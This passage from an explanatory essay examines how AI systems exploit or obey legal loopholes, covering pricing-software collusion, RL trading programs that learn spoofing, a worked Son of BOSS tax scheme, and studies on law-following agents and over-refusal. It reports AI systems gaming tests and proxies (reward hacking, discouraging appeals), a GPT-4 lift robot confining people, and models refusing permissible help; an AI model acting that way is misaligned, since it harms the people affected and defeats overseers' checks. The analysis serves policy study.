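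A ruling about Las Vegas hotels shows a limit of existing law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), guests complained that competing hotels had licensed the same pricing software and that room prices had risen. They did not claim on appeal that the software pooled the hotels' confidential information. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case because several firms may independently buy the same product without restraining trade. RealPage's settlement has a similar limit. If every landlord in a city used a capable program that tracked advertised rents and learned not to undercut them, tenants might pay as much as before without any landlord sharing confidential data.

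Several states have passed laws restricting pricing software. New York's, signed in October 2025, forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines information from several landlords. Connecticut adopted a similar ban the same year. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an unlawful agreement, and it prohibits pressuring anyone to adopt a price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs under the state's competition law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

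New York's law goes further than the Sherman Act in one respect: a tenant does not have to show that the landlords agreed with each other. California mostly keeps the requirement of an agreement but makes it easier to allege one. Its definition covers programs that two or more people use, so it would not cover the programs in Calvano's experiment if each firm had trained its own. Both states wrote their laws for the software that caused the scandal, which is reasonable because there is much better evidence of harm from shared software than from separate programs that learn to collude. But this leaves a gap for separate programs, which more capable AI is likely to widen.

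### Laws that depend on what somebody intended

Other laws depend on a person's state of mind. Since 2010, American law has prohibited "spoofing" in futures markets, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept. A trader who wants to buy cheaply might place large orders to sell, wait for the price to fall as others react, buy, and then cancel the sell orders. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted of spoofing, had used a program. Prosecutors could prove his intent partly because the programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work as decoys.

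Suppose a firm trains a program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for profit. The program may discover that large orders followed by quick cancellations are profitable. Nobody at the firm asked for decoys, so no programmer could testify to such a request. Lawmakers had no reason to consider whether the program itself intends to cancel its orders. If it is a language model that writes out its plans, a court might find something that looks like intent in them, much as GPT-4's notes mentioned price wars, but a plain trading program leaves only a list of orders.

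A requirement of fault can be too demanding when a machine causes harm that nobody intended, but it can also disappear altogether when accusations are automated, as they were under Robodebt. The 10 per cent penalty was justified only if the recipient had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. The department charged it automatically, with no evidence of such a failure beyond the average itself.

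Legislators could prohibit the conduct regardless of intent. For spoofing, this would be drastic, because honest traders also cancel a large share of their orders as prices move. Often they differ from Coscia only in their intent when placing the order.

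## Ways of holding AI systems to the purpose of a law

When nobody can prove a program's intent, lawmakers can ban the conduct whatever the motive, as they could with spoofing, but this is a blunt approach. A subtler one is to change the law so that defeating its purpose also breaks it. Developers can also change their systems to follow the law's purpose even where its wording leaves a gap.

### Writing the purpose into the law

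The town with the park could begin its by-law with a purpose clause, such as "this by-law exists to keep the park quiet". Judges use such clauses to interpret doubtful words, so this one might help a court decide that a low-flying drone counts as a vehicle. But a purpose clause usually doesn't forbid anything itself. The man with the loudspeaker would still be obeying the ban, because "vehicle" cannot be read to include a loudspeaker. To stop him, the town needs an enforceable standard, such as "nobody may unreasonably disturb the quiet of the park".

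Arms treaties show that a standard can close a loophole without preventing evasion. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, and Germany responded with the "pocket battleship", which carried unusually heavy guns on a hull officially of that size. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 instead bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so there is no numerical limit for a laboratory to stay just under. The Soviet Union joined the convention and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway. The standard may even have made evasion harder to prove, since a government can always say that its stocks are for vaccine research.

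Standards also make the law less predictable, but AI could reduce this problem by making advice on them cheaper. Kaplow pointed out that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to use. Suppose a rule costs $200,000 to write and $10 each time someone needs advice on it, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $100 each time. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 2,000 uses. If a language model cuts the price of advice on the standard to $15, the rule becomes cheaper only after 36,000 uses. Each time the legislature spends $50,000 closing a gap in the rule, that threshold rises by 10,000 uses.

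But cheap advice is useful only if it is good, and the models in the car crash experiment treated a standard as a second rule. Rules may also be less predictable than their defenders claim. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan questioned that claim in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), an article on "creative compliance", in which companies use the letter of the rules to escape control without breaking them. Those who can afford to search a rule for gaps benefit most from its certainty.

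Most legal systems compromise by applying rules to common situations and a standard to unusual ones. This works while unusual cases are rare. If thousands of people each use a different workaround written by a model, courts have to consider every one on its merits, and the workarounds continue in the meantime.

### One tax scheme under an anti-avoidance test

Tax law has gone furthest in backing up detailed rules with a general standard. A general anti-avoidance rule lets the authorities cancel the tax benefit of a scheme even if it complies with every detailed provision. Britain's rule, introduced in 2013, applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and courts consider whether the result fits the policy behind the provisions. Before applying the rule, the tax authority must seek the opinion of an independent panel.

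The American version is narrower. In 2010, Congress added the economic substance test, which judges had developed, to the tax code. To pass, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

Suppose a company's planning software proposes a simplified version of Son of BOSS, a tax scheme that advisers sold to wealthy Americans around 2000. The company pays $10.1 million for an option on the euro, a contract that pays out if the euro's price passes a certain level. It sells an almost identical option for $10 million, so it has spent only $100,000. It then transfers both options to a partnership and claims to have invested $10.1 million. It says its obligation under the option it sold does not reduce this figure, because it may never have to pay. It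 then sells its share of the partnership for $100,000, the real value of the two options together, and reports a loss of $10 million. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, the reported loss saves the company $2.1 million in tax.

The scheme fails the first part of the test because the two options almost cancel out, so the company's position has hardly changed. Under the code, expected profit counts only if it is substantial compared with the tax saved. An adviser might put the expected profit at $20,000, since the pair could make money if the euro ended in a narrow range, but that is less than 1 per cent of the tax saved. The scheme also fails the second part, because the company had no reason to buy the options except tax. Since failing either part is enough, the company owes the $2.1 million plus a penalty of 20 per cent if it disclosed the scheme, or 40 per cent if it did not.

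The test deters schemes only if the authorities find them. Ignoring fees, a company facing the 40 per cent penalty still gains on average if the government defeats its scheme less than 71 per cent of the time (1/1.4). Since 2004, Britain has therefore also required promoters of certain tax schemes to report them. It is unclear who would report a scheme promoted by a chatbot.

AI also makes it harder to judge a transaction by its purpose. If a program trained to maximise profit after tax picked the options from a million possible trades, perhaps nobody at the company had a purpose in mind. A court could still compare the company's position before and after the trade. Lawmakers who expect machines to plan transactions therefore have a reason to shift from tests of motive towards tests of effect.

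The obvious objection to such rules is that they leave honest taxpayers unsure where planning ends and abuse begins. Britain's panel partly addresses this, and advance rulings would too, though companies might use them to test schemes. A bigger limitation is that the economic substance doctrine catches only transactions with little real effect. It would not catch the drug companies that sued generic rivals twice, because their lawsuits made patients pay more for years. To extend the idea to patent law, a court would have to decide what patent law is for, which is much harder than noticing that two options cancel out.

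### Searching a bill for gaps

Lawmakers can also look for loopholes in a bill before it becomes law. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on using law to guide AI, suggest that AI systems could "penetration-test" laws, as security experts test a computer network by trying to break in. The drafters would write down the bill's purpose, then ask a model to play each kind of person the bill affects and earn as much as possible under its terms. Lawyers would sort the resulting plans by whether they rely on a drafting error, a real gap or a deliberate concession. The drafters would then revise the bill and repeat the search.

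The evidence for this is indirect but encouraging. In SocioHack, a fairly small model recovered most of the later amendments to real rules. But even a good search will miss some gaps. Suppose a bill has 40 gaps and the drafters find 32. If a company's newer model has a one-in-four chance of spotting each of the remaining eight, it has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. The search still helps, because most companies need a gap that suits their own business, and eight gaps will suit fewer businesses than 40 would.

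Whether lawmakers or the people they regulate gain more from AI depends largely on timing. A government can spend six months testing a bill in private. It can also choose a form of law that leaves little to exploit, such as a licensing system that forbids everything it does not expressly permit. Once the bill is public, however, companies can study it with every new model, while the government has to go back to the legislature to amend it. Companies also know their own plans, which the government does not, and they adopt new software faster than most public bodies. They may need to find only one good gap in the law.

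Lawmakers probably have the advantage in a small number of important statutes, if they use the best models and keep testing after the law takes effect. They are unlikely to have it across the whole body of law, much of which has been safe only because nobody could afford the lawyers to search it for loopholes. Amending laws faster would help. The US export control office, for example, can issue a rule before collecting comments, although even that did not let it keep up with Nvidia's redesigned chips. But when officials act before consulting, they are more likely to miss that a rule will affect people they never meant it to.

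Testing a bill for gaps also creates a risk. A list of the gaps helps anyone who wants to exploit them, and a lobbyist could run the same search to find a harmless-looking amendment that would open a new gap.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Another approach is to build respect for law into the AI system. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, AI agents should refuse illegal orders and refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman". Under their proposal, the law would place duties on the agent itself, much as it does on companies. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the ordinary law of agency, under which an employee who breaks the law for an employer remains accountable for it.

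Lawsuits are a weak check on officials, who often have legal immunity. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that an agent built only to carry out its user's wishes would lack the fear of prison, concern for reputation and personal morality that restrain a human official. The 2025 article suggests that, to enforce the duty, governments could approve agents before using them, courts could cancel contracts that an AI henchman had obtained, and chips could block agents that lack a certificate.

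A loophole is legal, however, so an agent that merely obeys the law could use one. Whether it would depends largely on how it works out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having the agent predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. American federal judges already do something similar when they have to predict how a state's highest court would rule. An agent using this method would refuse to carry out the Son of BOSS tax shelter, because courts reject such schemes even when the wording of the law allows them.

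Predicting how courts would rule holds an AI system to a law's purpose only as far as courts would enforce it. Before 2003, this method would not have stopped an agent from suing generic drug makers a second time to delay their products again, because the law allowed the second delay. Prediction also gives little guidance on rules that seldom reach a court, including many that bind the executive branch.

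Someone must also decide how likely a plan must be to break the law before the agent refuses it. Suppose the agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that a court would find a plan unlawful. If it refuses only plans that are more likely unlawful than not, it will go ahead, and three in ten such plans will break the law. With a 10 per cent threshold, it will reject all such plans, including the seven in ten that are legal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the threshold open. They doubt that an agent should have to obey every law, and they note that legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

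Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system might go beyond prediction and adopt what Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct instead of calculating the likely punishment. A driver with this attitude keeps out of the park even when no warden is watching. They would also borrow from the professional codes that forbid lawyers to make frivolous claims. Nobody yet knows how to reliably train a system to adopt the internal point of view. If developers reward a model for its score on a test of legal compliance, it may learn to break the law in ways the test misses.

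### What Statutory AI adds

Existing models do not reliably refuse to help with crimes. *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 5,747 requests for unlawful help, based on court judgments from China and the United States and covering 269 types of offence. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave some assistance with nearly half of the requests. The ten models helped more often with common, less extreme offences, such as illegal gambling, than with severe crimes. Training other models on standard safety datasets did little to reduce the problem and sometimes made it worse.

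One proposed remedy is to show a model the relevant statute and ask it to correct itself. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method by replacing the principles with articles of the French penal code. A classifier first assigned each request to one or more of five subjects, such as fraud or discrimination. The model answered the request, read the articles on that subject, explained whether its answer could lead to a violation, and rewrote it.

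Delage and colleagues tried this on 1,000 requests designed to trick models into giving harmful answers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5 rated as harmful.

| Model | Original answer | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

Statutory AI also took less than half as long, because it needed one round of revision instead of four. But the comparison doesn't show that the law itself made the difference. The statutory method told the model what kind of harm to look for, while the other method drew its principles at random. The statutory instructions also banned anything that might encourage harmful acts "directly, indirectly, or even in a fictional or creative context". Delage and colleagues acknowledge that the subject labels alone might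 be enough. Running the experiment with the labels but without the statutes would test this.

The experiment also provides little evidence about loopholes, because every request invited an answer that a criminal statute plainly covers. A more relevant test would ask for plans that comply with an article but defeat its purpose, and would count how often the model noticed. Delage and colleagues asked their models whether an answer could lead to a violation "even minimally". That question would not reveal such a plan, because the plan contains no violation.

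### Whose intent a model serves

Developers already publish documents that describe how their models should behave. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec required its models to comply with applicable laws and ranked conflicting instructions in a "chain of command". Anthropic's original constitution for Claude drew some of its principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, although the revised version does not.

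Intent alignment, a separate goal of AI safety research, means that an agent reliably does what its user intended. Developers do not yet know how to achieve it, according to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues.

Getting a model to follow its user's intent would help with reward hacking, because a user who asks for working code does not want a program that merely passes the tests. It would help less with statutes, because the model would be following the user's intent, not the legislature's. A taxpayer who asks for the lowest possible bill may want a loophole, and a model that understands him well will look for one. Duties to obey the law or avoid harm limit what the model may do for him, but a legal scheme that costs each of a million strangers a few dollars could easily comply with both.

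### Reading rules consistently

Any document of this kind needs interpretation, as statutes do. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was a robot operating a lift and gave it Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. These laws forbid a robot from letting a human come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them on the grounds that confinement had become the greater harm.

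To measure how much readings vary, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Claude's original constitution and asked five models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one requiring answers to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

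Courts reduce this kind of variation with canons of construction, conventional guidelines for reading legal texts. Under one canon, a judge should not add something the text leaves out. He and his colleagues wrote twelve instructions based on canons and on broader theories such as textualism and purposivism. Giving all the models the same instruction usually brought their answers closer together on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, though for some of these rules only a few of the instructions helped.

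They also tried rewriting rules. This time, one model read each rule in twelve different ways, and they measured the disagreement among the twelve verdicts as entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of readings that give the verdict *y*. *D* is 0 if all twelve agree, 0.41 if they split eleven to one, and 1 if they split evenly. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered the average. Changing the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" lowered the average from 0.413 to 0.033. The results for four other rules were similar.

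However, rewriting a rule to make its interpretation more consistent can weaken its purpose. One original rule required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version only says that answers must not "promote or condone" them. Readers agree more about the new version, with an entropy of 0.027 instead of 0.265, because it requires less. A neutral description of how a medieval court used torture easily satisfies the new rule but arguably fails the original. Most of the seven people who compared the rules saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer looking for a loophole would find one immediately. As He and colleagues accept, their method does not guarantee a result that matches what the rule's author intended.

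Canons carry a similar risk when a model applies them to real statutes. Its copies will all find the same gaps if they follow a narrow canon, or override the same legislative bargains if they read broadly.

### Checking results and asking a person

Harmless-sounding requests can produce loopholes, as they did in SocioHack, so developers need to check plans as well as requests. Before an agent acts, a separate model could list the people the law protects and estimate how the plan would affect them. In the delivery company's case, the model would estimate how loud the park would be, regardless of how the by-law classifies drones.

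The operator can then compare the forecast with what happens. An instruction to suspend Robodebt if tribunals reversed more than, say, 5 per cent of the debts they reviewed might have stopped it within months. Any such measure is a proxy, so a system trained to keep the reversal rate low could learn to discourage appeals. Operators can reduce this risk by using several measures and leaving them out of the training reward.

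When the wording of a law conflicts with its purpose, an AI agent can refer the decision to a person. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law of agency already requires human agents to sometimes ask for clarification before they act. The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. If a program makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 2 per cent of them, reviewers who spend 15 minutes on each will need 50 hours a day. That is about seven full-time staff, which a benefits agency could afford. At 20 per cent, the agency would need about seventy, and they would probably start approving whatever the program suggested. Referral therefore works best where hard cases are rare and the program can identify them, but current models are formalistic and will probably miss some cases in which a clear rule produces an unjust result.

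### When a model is too loyal to rules

A model can also respect rules too much. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) wrote 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. In most of them, the rule did not deserve obedience because the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, it had been applied unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. One of these requests involved a journalist working under an authoritarian government's censorship. The requests in which the rule was fair served as controls.

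The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of responses about bad rules and 4.2 per cent of responses about fair ones. Many of the requests involved knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system, but the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the time when the researchers excluded those requests. In more than half of the refusals, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the refusals well.

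Some of these refusals were probably reasonable. The researchers counted a response as help only if it told the user how to evade the rule, so explaining how to appeal to a tribunal counted as a refusal. They also kept only cases whose injustice would be obvious to any moderate observer, but a real user tells one side of the story, and a model usually cannot check whether the landlord changed the rule after the tenant signed.

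More permissive models are not necessarily better. xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests about bad rules, but also with 33.5 per cent of those about fair ones. Suppose that one in five real requests concerns a rule that deserves to be broken. Out of 1,000 requests, the average model would help with about 49 of the 200 about bad rules and 34 of the 800 about fair ones. Grok 4 would help with 116 and 268 respectively, so seven in ten of the people it helped would be evading a fair rule.

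GPT-4o's willingness to assist with crimes and the later models' refusals both suggest that developers can make a model more or less cautious about rule-breaking in general, but have had much less success teaching it which rules matter and why. The two studies used different models and requests, so they don't show a trend over time.

Strict obedience could also change a law's practical effect. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and that legislators may never have meant some rules to apply every time. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency.

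### Who may put purpose above the text

Schauer's argument for sometimes keeping to a rule's words becomes much stronger when one mistaken view of the rule's purpose affects everybody at once. A judge who puts a statute's purpose above its wording does so in one case, in public and with reasons, and a higher court can reverse her. A language model may do the same in a million private conversations, where nobody would be able to appeal or even see the pattern.

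Neither users nor developers nor courts should have this power alone. Users have a stake in the answer, and developers are not elected. Courts have the authority, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country. They suggest that three judges, drawn at random from different places, should hear such disputes first, as three-judge panels already do in certain American election cases.

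Some laws are so unjust that no AI system should help enforce them. Kolt and colleagues name laws that support genocide or slavery, and mention international human rights as a possible guide. They are less sure about cases such as a lawful tax that falls mainly on a minority too weak to change it. An AI system that chose for itself which taxes to respect would soon damage the rule of law, even if it usually chose well.

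How freely an AI system should act on a law's purpose could reasonably depend on its role. When it acts for a company that the law binds, it can decline to use a profitable loophole if doing so would plainly defeat the law's purpose. If it is wrong, the company loses some money and can overrule it. When it advises someone, it should explain what the words allow, what the law seems to be for and how a court might react, then let them decide. For example, the family that wanted to hire an Irish maid had a right to know that Congress had exempted servants.

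An administrator's system needs the tightest limits, because its interpretations apply to people who never chose it. If the software that calculated Universal Credit had quietly excused Pantellerisco from the benefit cap because she worked the required hours, she would have been better off. But ministers would have lost control of a rule Parliament had approved, and the same freedom would let the program cut someone else's payments in the name of some other purpose. It would be safer for the software to apply the regulations, report that a woman who works the required hours keeps failing the earnings test, and send her case to an official who can change the result.
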